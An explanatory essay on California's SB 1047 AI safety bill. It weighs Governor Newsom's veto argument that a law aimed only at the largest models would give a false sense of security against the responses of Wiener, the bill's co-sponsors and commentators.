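# How supporters of SB 1047 answered Newsom's claim that it would give a false sense of security

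## The bill and the reason Newsom gave for vetoing it, September 2024

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature had passed it by the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One reason he gave was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Supporters replied mainly that rules covering some dangerous models protect people better than no rules, and that if Newsom found the bill too narrow, he should have asked for a broader one. Both replies depend on what the bill contained and on exactly what Newsom objected to, which is not as clear as it first appears.

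### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a short list of disasters it called "critical harms". The list included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

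Before training began, the bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe tests for whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the developer would shut it down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

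The shutdown requirement was narrower than its nickname, the "kill switch", suggested. It covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, not those that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed this requirement and the question of which developers the bill covered among the points that opponents had misdescribed.

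The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing for damages and court orders. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, pointed out that the bill's underlying standard already existed, since ordinary tort law obliges AI developers to take reasonable care. The bill would have specified what that care involves and let the state act against a company that refused to test.

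The bill's whistleblower clause is relevant to Newsom's complaint about smaller models because it applied to some of them. It protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with evidence that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". This protection applied only at companies that also made a large model.

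### Which models it covered, and who could change that

Everything else in the bill applied to covered models, which had to meet two conditions. Training had to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, a quantity known as compute, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model trained further on additional data, counted as a new covered model if the original was covered, the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and the computing for it cost more than $10 million. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* mistakenly presents the compute and cost thresholds as alternatives, which would have made the bill considerably broader.

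Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, traced the compute figure to the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and described the cost test as a way to exclude small companies. The bill would have covered hardly any of the models that existed at the time. A San Francisco Chronicle report, republished by Government Technology as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, said the bill targeted programs "of a kind that mostly don't exist yet".

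Newsom asked in his veto message for a law that could adapt. SB 1047 would have let the state change both compute thresholds without passing another bill. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating them, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds used in federal rules, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers.

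| Test | Before 2027 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, initial training | More than 10^26 operations | Agency sets the figure |
| Cost, initial training | More than $100 million | Fixed, apart from inflation |
| Compute, fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Agency sets the figure |
| Cost, fine-tuning | More than $10 million | Fixed, apart from inflation |

The agency could have raised or lowered the compute thresholds, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have brought in a model that cost less than $100 million to train. A price of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar for every 10^18. Once cloud computing gets cheaper than that, a developer can pass 10^26 operations and still spend too little to be covered. The agency also could not have added a test based on where or how people use a model. California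 would have needed a new statute to cover a cheap but dangerous model, or a dangerous use of an ordinary one.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) framed the matter as a choice between regulating models based on their cost and the number of computations behind them, and regulating them based on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security about how well the technology was being controlled, because it focused only on the most expensive and largest models, while smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

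Newsom made two predictions in that passage, one about models and one about what people would come to believe. He may have been right, but he gave no evidence for either. He named no small model that had come close to causing a critical harm, and he cited no survey or earlier case in which a partial safety law had given the public a false sense of security. Later in the same message, he criticized the bill for lacking evidence.

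The sentence about smaller models also ends oddly, with "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. The wording doesn't quite make sense, since small models becoming dangerous would not in itself curtail innovation. Presumably Newsom meant that the bill would slow useful work at the large developers while missing dangers elsewhere. If so, he was objecting both that the bill covered too little and that it burdened developers too much.

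Newsom also wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. This is an accurate description of the text. A developer's duties depended on the model's size and capacity for critical harm, and were the same whether the developer's customers ran a power station or a help desk.

Newsom's accompanying charge, that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", is weaker. The bill's duties fell on the developer, largely at training and release, and a business that simply used the finished model for a basic function would have had none. A developer, however, could not have escaped testing and audits by promising that its model would only answer customer queries. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, was blunter in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that the bill did not restrict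 functions at all and addressed only whether a model was safe to release, and that regulation by function is what would burden basic functions.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how fast these systems are improving and in what direction. The objection had some merit. The findings at the start of the bill list what AI "may" have the potential to do and cite no measurements, and the 10^26 figure matched a federal one. The agency would have begun adjusting that figure to the evidence only later, in the regulations due by 2027. Supporters did have some evidence. Kohler and Klaus quote the AI developer Anthropic, which told policymakers that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts showed a trend toward serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. But this was expert judgement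 about the trend, and Newsom wanted the trend measured first.

### Too few models, or the wrong target

The false-security claim can mean two different things, and they call for different laws.

On one reading of Newsom's claim, the bill would have given a false sense of security because it covered too few models. If someone had trained a cheap model specialized in biology that turned out to be good at designing pathogens, SB 1047 would not have applied, and people who had heard that California now regulated dangerous AI would have been wrong to relax. On this reading, the remedy is a similar law with lower thresholds or none. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) tied the phrase to the bill's omission of smaller systems on the day of the veto. The Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Newsom vetoes AI bill*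 (2024) gave a similar account, citing a person with knowledge of the governor's thinking who said Newsom would prefer a framework covering all models. Dugar (2024), in *California’s Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill, WSJ reports*, repeated the Journal's account for Reuters, but it still rests on one unnamed source.

On the other reading of Newsom's objection, the bill regulated the wrong thing. The danger depends on how people use AI, so a law that regulates models gives a false sense of security however many models it covers. Another passage of the Wall Street Journal's coverage, quoted by thezvi, says that smaller models sometimes handle sensitive decisions about electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones may do nothing riskier than customer service. The remedy on this reading is use-based regulation, meaning rules that depend on what a system is used for. A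 legislature could adopt such rules without regulating the training of large models at all.

Lawyers at the time read Newsom's words in the second sense. Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) compared his language about high-risk environments and critical decisions to Colorado's SB 205, passed that May, and to AB 2930, a California bill on automated decisions that had failed in August. Read this way, his objection is far from Wiener's subject, since Colorado's law is about algorithms that discriminate against consumers and would do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

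The message supports both readings. Its phrase "focusing only on" the largest models suggests that Newsom wanted more models covered, but its opening choice between computations and actual risks and its whole passage on deployment suggest that he wanted a different kind of rule. Reporters were understandably confused. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) begins, despite its headline, by reporting that Newsom had found the bill "insufficiently broad".

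*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release that the Office of the Governor of California issued the same day, does not settle which reading is right. It says that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. The word "comprehensive", which Newsom did not use in the veto message, fits the first reading best. But the passage the release quotes from the message is the one on deployment and basic functions, and it leaves out the sentence about false security. The release also presents the veto alongside 17 other AI bills that Newsom had signed that month.

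### What he had said at Dreamforce

Twelve days before the veto, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, Newsom worried that the bill would do too much. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He spoke of a chilling effect on AI development, "particularly in the open source community", as Covington & Burling recorded it, and asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He called the narrower AI bills he signed that day "surgical". In the remarks these outlets reported, he didn't complain that SB 1047 left out smaller models.

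The remarks fit the second reading of the veto, since someone who thinks the risk lies in how models are used will see a law on the models themselves as a burden on developers for little gain. The remarks are much harder to reconcile with the first reading. Many startups build on models that larger companies give away, such as Meta's Llama, and Government Technology reported that these startups feared liability would make those companies stop giving them away. Lower thresholds would have put the same duties directly on some small developers.

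It is unclear how much weight to give these remarks. Newsom was speaking to a technology audience and had not yet announced a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) noted that his interviewer, the Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, is godfather to his eldest child. In the same article, Newsom recalled listening backstage as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign, and said that with a bill like this one it "depends on who the last person on the call was".

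Newsom supported regulating AI in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and he expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He added that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act. He promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on another approach, but he did not say how small a model it should reach or which uses it should cover.

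## What Wiener, the sponsoring groups and the researchers said after the veto

Supporters of SB 1047 began responding on the day of the veto, 29 September 2024. Most lamented the veto and said little about Newsom's reasons for it. Wiener, the main exception, disputed several of the governor's arguments but did not repeat the phrase "false sense of security". The groups that co-sponsored the bill did not address Newsom's false-security claim.

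### Wiener's statement

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener accused Newsom of contradicting himself. He wrote that, according to the governor, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and the risks are urgent "but we must move with caution". "Doesn't go far enough" presumably refers to Newsom's complaint that the bill left out smaller models, which makes this the closest any of the bill's official backers came that day to answering the false-security claim directly.

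Wiener's reply is good if Newsom meant that the bill covered too few models, but weaker if he wanted the law to depend on how people use AI. Wiener did not address the second possibility, in which Newsom could have called the bill both too narrow and too strict without contradicting himself.

Wiener wrote that the large AI companies had made "admirable commitments" to limit the risks, but that nobody could enforce them and such promises "rarely work out well for the public". The veto, he wrote, left companies trying to build an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The commitments included safeguards that several companies had agreed to with the White House in 2023, such as testing their models and sharing information about them. The bill's supporters said it would have made similar steps compulsory, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to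 Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*.

Here Wiener was comparing the bill with having no rules, whereas Newsom had compared it with a better law that did not yet exist. Wiener could have added that promises nobody can enforce, like an incomplete law, can make people feel safer than they are. After the veto, California was left mostly with such promises.

Wiener exaggerated somewhat. Developers still had their ordinary tort duty of reasonable care, and the bill would have covered few if any existing models, although KQED reported that some experts thought this could change within a year. So when he wrote that "we are all less safe as a result", he was talking mostly about protection from models that companies had yet to build.

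Wiener was least convincing on evidence. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, saying "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. But Newsom had asked for measurements of how fast AI was improving, and the drafters' reputations don't provide those. Wiener made a better argument in an interview for KQED's *California Blinks*. He said people are already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and the question is whether large AI models will make it easier for them. That explains why a bill about catastrophes would concentrate on the most capable models, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are safe.

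### The governor's silence while the bill was changing

Wiener also objected to the timing of Newsom's criticism, writing that he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". He told KQED that Newsom's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was going through the legislature. He said that during that time he had met some of the bill's fiercest opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and the large technology companies, and had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism.

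The complaint matters here because a legislature can amend a bill to widen its coverage. Lowering a threshold is easy to draft, though harder to pass. The amendments KQED described instead loosened the bill. Wiener cut back the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster occurs, and he dropped a planned oversight division in the state's Department of Technology.

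Wiener is not a neutral source, but another of Newsom's vetoes that weekend gives Wiener's complaint some support. The day before rejecting SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human operators in driverless trucks. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said in that veto message that he had offered several amendments and that they had not been accepted. He made no such statement in his message on SB 1047.

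The governor's office also had plenty of time to raise its concerns. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview by two law scholars, Wiener recalled publishing an outline of the bill near the end of the 2023 session, about a year before the veto. He texted the link to investors and senior technology people, whether or not he expected them to like it, and heard almost nothing back. Before introducing the full bill, he sent drafts to several people who later opposed it, and some told him it looked reasonable. His memory of these events isn't perfect, since in the same interview he placed Newsom's remark that the bill had "created its own weather system" in the veto message, when Newsom had said it days earlier.

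Even if Wiener was right about all of this, Newsom's objection could be correct despite coming late. His earlier silence is better evidence of how much he wanted a broader bill than of whether a narrow one would have misled the public.

### What the co-sponsors said

In California, outside organizations can formally co-sponsor a bill and help negotiate its details, as Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, explained to 80,000 Hours in 2026. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Their joint response of 29 September, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), included a statement from each group and one from Wiener. None of the three groups' representatives mentioned a false sense of security or Newsom's warning about smaller models, so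 their view of the claim has to be inferred from what they said about the veto.

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because experts had warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". By this reasoning, waiting for a more complete law is dangerous even if SB 1047 had gaps. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, made the same argument to The Hill. He said that a year is "a lifetime in terms of the generations of these systems" and that AI would become harder to regulate as it spread through society. The strength of this argument against Newsom depends on how soon dangerous models arrive, and neither man gave a date.

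Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, wrote that the bill's failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", which she said wanted to preserve a hands-off regime and its profits. She did not allow that Newsom might have meant what he wrote. Calvin later made much the same point to Politico in milder terms, saying in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that supporters had been up against an industry "not used to substantive regulations". They may have been right about the lobbying, but a governor who gives in to lobbyists can still offer a sound reason for a veto, and Olle did not examine Newsom's.

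In her group's own release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she wrote that people were still "at the mercy of Big Tech, hoping for self-regulation and voluntary commitments", although 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. An opinion article in The Guardian that favored the bill acknowledged that sympathetic groups had commissioned or run the polls. When one pollster worked with an opponent to test the arguments against the bill, 62 percent of Californians still supported it. However, support for a bill does not show how much protection people expect from it.

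Olle also said that most voters "don't trust companies to prioritize safety on their own". Polls on trust in companies can't show how such voters would react to a partial law. They might stay wary, or they might relax because the state was now watching the companies, which was Newsom's worry.

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, came closest to addressing public confidence, apparently without meaning to. He warned that without safeguards like those in the bill, people might soon use AI to disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, "leading to even more public distrust in AI". Newsom feared that people would trust a partial law too much. Both could be right, since Gandhi was talking about confidence in AI rather than in regulation. Gandhi offered no more evidence for his prediction than Newsom had for his.

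### Supporters who called the bill a start

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was milder. In a post that KQED quoted, he wrote that the final bill "was not perfect" but was "a promising first step" toward reducing severe risks. Anthropic had helped shape the amendments and judged the bill good on balance without formally endorsing it. Campaigners wanted others to voice their disappointment online, and circulated posts by Clark and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as examples.

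Clark admitted that the bill was incomplete and supported it anyway. He did not present this as an answer to Newsom, but it could be one, because people would have had less reason to think the law dealt with every danger if officials had described it the same way. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that supported the bill, was similarly restrained, telling Politico that the bill "could have bought us some time".

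Other supporters were less modest in their claims. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the bill "simply aimed" to hold the largest companies to promises they had already made. He also said that the veto left Californians vulnerable to cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and biological weapons, and that it was "massively increasing the likelihood of an AI disaster". A bill that only enforced existing promises would probably not have made so large a difference. Anyone who believed his warning might have expected too much of the law, as Newsom feared.

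Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told KQED that Wiener's amendments had "watered down" the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic, but he still thought the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that nobody would make it clean up after itself. His view is awkward for both sides, because a mostly symbolic law is the kind most likely to give false reassurance but can also put companies on notice.

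### Hinton and Bengio

Supporters often cited the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Both backed SB 1047, but their statements about it were not replies to the veto.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears to have published a response to Newsom's false-security claim. Wiener's release quotes Hinton at length, saying that the bill "takes a very sensible approach", that the risks call for "legislation with real teeth", and that California is a natural place to start, but the quotation doesn't mention Newsom's message. Bengio's article supporting the bill in Fortune appeared before the veto, and Fortune (2024) quoted him in August calling it "a positive and reasonable step". The co-sponsors offered journalists interviews with Bengio on 29 September, so he may have commented to a journalist.

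Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks, and the Center for AI Policy repeated the phrase in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill*. The description is a good answer to opponents who thought the bill too harsh, but a weaker one to Newsom's claim about a false sense of security, because a law that is light compared with the danger leaves much of the danger in place.

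### Later remarks

Wiener became more conciliatory as he prepared to try again. Soon after the veto he told Politico that if the bill's failure led to good policy, "that's a win in the long run". In January 2025 he told KQED that he respected the governor's decision but disagreed with it. By September 2025 his next AI safety bill, SB 53, was awaiting Newsom's signature, and in Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025), an interview for TechCrunch, he praised the veto message as "very comprehensive and thoughtful". He wanted Newsom to sign the new bill, so the compliment is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

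Wiener also said in that interview that SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field", and that other bills dealt with problems such as algorithmic discrimination, job losses and scams. He was defending a law that openly dealt with one category of risk. His defense answers the complaint that a safety law must cover every use of AI, but not Newsom's point that a small model might cause the same catastrophe as a large one.

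In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours asked Revanur whether SB 53, which Newsom had by then signed, could lead other lawmakers to think that a weak law was enough. This resembles the false-security claim, but it concerns legislators rather than the public. She replied that "the standard can totally keep rising", and pointed out that the Illinois legislature had just passed a requirement for outside audits, which SB 53 lacks. The Illinois example shows that California's weaker law did not prevent a stronger bill in one other state, but it is little evidence of what ordinary people believed.

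In October 2025, Wiener himself made the remark that most helps Newsom's case. He told Frazier and colleagues that both sides had read things into SB 1047 that were not there. Opponents described the bill as far more sweeping than its text, and supporters were "envisioning it as being bigger than it actually was". He was describing people in a political fight, not a public living under the law, and he didn't connect the remark to the veto message. Still, if people who followed the bill closely overestimated it, people who knew only that California had passed an AI safety law could easily have done the same.

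## Is partial regulation better than none, and did the veto imply broader rules?

In the days after the veto, writers and researchers outside the sponsoring groups answered Newsom's false-security claim more directly than the groups had. They made two arguments. The first was that rules covering some dangerous models leave people safer than no rules. The second was that Newsom's reasoning, if he meant it, implied broader rules, which he neither requested nor proposed. People often made both arguments in a single angry post, but one could be right even if the other was wrong.

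### Starting with the largest models

In the Jacobin article *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely took Newsom to be saying that large and small models can both be risky, and asked, "so we shouldn't regulate either?" Michael Cohen, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi, suggested regulating the bigger models first and amending the law later to cover more of them. Mowshowitz also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said a reason to treat the most expensive models differently was to keep it easy for startups and small businesses to enter the market.

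Cohen's plan to widen the law later depended on lawmakers returning to the subject, because the state agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test. A false sense of security might have stopped them.

Still, a safety law isn't harmful just because it is incomplete. SB 1047 would have left Californians worse off in the way Newsom described only if people believed it covered more than it did. This is plausible, since Wiener later admitted that even supporters had imagined the bill was bigger than it was. But the mistake would also have had to change what somebody did, because overestimating a law doesn't by itself make anyone less safe. For example, a company might have released a small biology model without testing it, or legislators might have put off a law on cheaper models. Finally, the added danger would have had to exceed the protection that the law gave against large models.

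Complacency would cancel the law's benefit if it raised the risk from uncovered models by as much as the law cut the risk from covered ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that covered models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, that uncovered models carry a 0.5% chance, and that the law cuts the risk from covered models by 30%. The law would then remove 0.3 percentage points of risk a year, and complacency would have to raise the risk from uncovered models from 0.5% to 0.8%, a 60% increase, to cancel that gain. If uncovered models also carried a 1% risk, a 30% increase would be enough. In general, the increase needed is the law's percentage cut multiplied by the ratio of covered risk to uncovered risk.

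Complacency could also do harm by delaying a broader law. Suppose that after a veto the state would take one year to pass a law that cut the risk from all models by 30%, and that signing the narrow bill would delay that law. Signing lowers risk by 0.3 points during the year of waiting. Each year of delay after that raises risk by 0.15 points, because people go without protection from uncovered models. The veto would be safer only if the delay lasted more than two years, or more than one year if all models were equally dangerous.

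| Yearly risk from uncovered models (illustrative) | Rise in that risk that cancels the law's benefit | Delay to a broader law that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 2 years |
| 1% | 30% | 1 year |
| 2% | 15% | 6 months |

Newsom predicted that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". That matters to his prediction of a false sense of security because, as the table shows, the more dangerous small models are, the less complacency it takes to make a partial law harmful. It also takes less complacency if the law achieves little. If large companies were already doing most of what SB 1047 required and it cut their risk by only 5%, a 10% rise in a 0.5% risk from uncovered models would cancel the benefit.

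The false-security claim could be true, but Newsom offered no evidence that people would misunderstand the law, or that anyone who did would act differently. His supporters might fairly reply that nobody had measured the bill's benefits either. But he used the claim to justify a veto, and a merely possible harm is a poor reason to reject a bill that would have had some effect on the models most people considered the most dangerous.

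Newsom could have used a better argument from Shmi, a reader commenting on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Sad times for AI safety*. Shmi sided with Newsom because regulating only large models would encourage developers to make small models with the same abilities, and so spread dangerous models more widely. Shmi compared this to a nuclear regulator restricting reactors by physical size and ignoring their energy output. This argument doesn't require the public to be confused. But developers already want smaller models because they are cheaper to run, so the bill would have made things worse only if its duties were costly enough to add much to that incentive. Shmi's comparison also suggests keeping the law but basing its threshold on what a model can do.

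Ashwinee Panda called the veto message "remarkably prescient" in another post that Mowshowitz quoted, predicting that dangerous abilities would start to appear in small models as more people copied the leading companies' distillation methods. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If Panda was right, the risk from models the bill didn't cover would grow. But a distilled model gets its abilities from the larger one, so tests on the larger model could have given some warning.

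A partial law can also be worse than none if its costs outweigh the protection it provides. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, looked for signs of a large cost in the stock market on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Prediction markets had given SB 1047 a 33% chance of becoming law the day before the veto, so share prices should have recovered about a third of whatever damage investors expected from it. He reported that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence against the more dramatic predictions of ruin. It provides little evidence about modest costs, which would be hard to detect in a normal day's trading, or about costs to university researchers, which share prices don't measure.

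### Whether Newsom would have signed a broader bill

Few of the bill's supporters believed that Newsom was worried about small models. Aaronson called the explanation "disingenuous" and wrote that no one on either side had taken it seriously. Alexander wasn't sure that "a single person in the world" held the opinion in the veto message. He wrote that opponents had feared the bill would reach small developers, and that supporters had gladly guaranteed it wouldn't.

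Shmi's comment shows that both men exaggerated, but the reactions of people who celebrated the veto mostly support what they said. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng was pleased that an "anti-innovation bill" had failed and that open source had escaped a major blow. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for recognizing a shared responsibility to help "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, dominate AI.

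Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that Pelosi thanked Newsom for protecting small developers when he had just criticized the bill for exempting small models, which it did to spare small companies. Brundage concluded that California's Democrats were not trying very hard to show "there was some principle here". The contrast mainly shows that Pelosi had not read the veto message closely. She had opposed the bill for her own reasons, and her understanding of the veto is weak evidence of what Newsom meant by it.

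Other critics predicted that a broader bill would fare no better. Piper wrote of Newsom that if there were a more comprehensive bill, "he'd veto that one too". Mowshowitz thought that a lower threshold, or none, would have made a veto more likely. Shakeel Hashim made a slightly different argument in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, calling it "nonsensical" to veto the bill in the hope of something more expansive, because such a bill had "even less chance of passing". A bill's chances of passing don't affect whether it would be a better law, but they do affect whether it is wise to wait for it. In the delay example above, a veto can be the safer choice only if the broader law eventually passes.

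Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a broader bill, because he never received one. But his remark at Dreamforce about a chilling effect on open-source developers supports the critics, as does the task he gave his experts. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment would help the state develop guardrails, with a focus on analyzing "frontier models", the most advanced models, which at the time were mostly the largest. That focus is odd if Newsom's concern was that the bill left out small, specialized models.

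Piper, Hashim and Alexander all blamed lobbyists or donors, as Olle had. But even if they were right and Newsom was insincere, his claim could still be true, because his motives don't show whether a partial law is safe.

The more useful half of the consistency argument concerns the bill's coverage rather than Newsom's motives. If the bill's fault was that it left out small models, adding them would fix it, while having no law would leave out the large ones too. Alexander made this point when he wrote that Newsom, by objecting that the bill did too little, was "ensuring that nothing gets regulated at all". "Nothing" was too strong as a prediction, because Newsom had promised to work with the legislature in its next session, but it accurately described what he had offered on small models. He could have sent Wiener a lower threshold or a test based on a model's abilities, but he didn't send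 either.

Like Wiener's charge of contradiction, this argument fails if Newsom wanted regulation based on how AI is used, because a bill with lower thresholds would have covered more models without basing the rules on their use.

Though scornful, Mowshowitz conceded that Newsom might be confused or might sincerely want a comprehensive bill. He suggested that supporters could come back with a stronger bill that covered everyone and "call his bluff".

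### The AI laws he did sign

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, was the only person Mowshowitz could find who thought that at least some of Newsom's words were genuine. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball pointed out that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session, by the governor's own count, and had made clear that he intended to regulate more. Ball wrote that anyone who followed the news only on the social network X would assume Newsom had given up on regulating AI. Ball was defending Newsom's interest in regulation in general, and could still have thought that Newsom would have vetoed a broader SB 1047.

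The 17 bills (the governor's office lists 18) deal mostly with other problems, such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising, digital copies of performers and the use of AI by health insurers. The closest to SB 1047 is SB 896, which requires California's emergency services office to analyze threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. None of the 18, as the governor's office describes them, requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic misuse.

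The best evidence for Newsom is AB 2013, a law on training data that he signed the day before the veto. The State of California's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) applies to any person, company or public agency that makes a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one. It has no minimum size, cost or amount of compute, and it covers free systems. By 1 January 2026, and before each later release, developers had to post a summary of their training data on their websites, including where the data came from and whether it contained copyrighted or personal information. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems made available only to a federal agency. A student who fine-tunes a small model and releases it to Californians may well have to comply.

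By signing AB 2013, Newsom showed that he would put duties on small developers, which counts against the idea that he would have rejected any broad AI law. But the law only requires developers to publish a description. Mowshowitz noted that they have to post it when they release a system, by which time most of the danger he worried about would already exist. Signing a light disclosure rule for everyone is therefore weak evidence that Newsom would require safety testing from everyone. Elon Musk's company xAI sued even over this light rule. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a federal judge refused to temporarily block California from enforcing the law against the company. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

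Newsom's decision to sign AB 2655 also supports the critics. The bill requires online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, but only if they have at least one million users in California. Deceptive videos can spread on smaller platforms too, and voters who had heard about the law might have trusted what they saw there. Newsom could have made his false-security objection to this bill in almost the same words.

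### Rules on uses, and people who ignore them

In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee defended Newsom's preference for regulating how AI is used. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who worries that criminals will put computer chips in bombs and hidden cameras, and so proposes that chipmakers test every chip for unreasonable risk. Chipmakers would learn little from the tests, because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera. Lee argued that AI models are similar, because nobody sells a bare model to consumers and its danger depends on the product around it, such as whether the product can act in the physical world and whether a human checks its decisions.

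Lee said that this was a separate question from how much to regulate, and that rules on finished systems could turn out stricter than SB 1047. If so, a governor could object to SB 1047 as the wrong kind of law and still want a great deal of regulation, which is a coherent answer to the consistency argument. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (John Bailey, 2024) defended the veto on similar grounds. It used a worse comparison, likening the bill to penalizing carmakers for accidents, but carmakers do have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, and courts hold them liable for defects.

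The idea behind Lee's argument came from *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in Normal Tech six months before the veto. Their main example was a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email can look like any message about a deadline, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in spam filters. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the product, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

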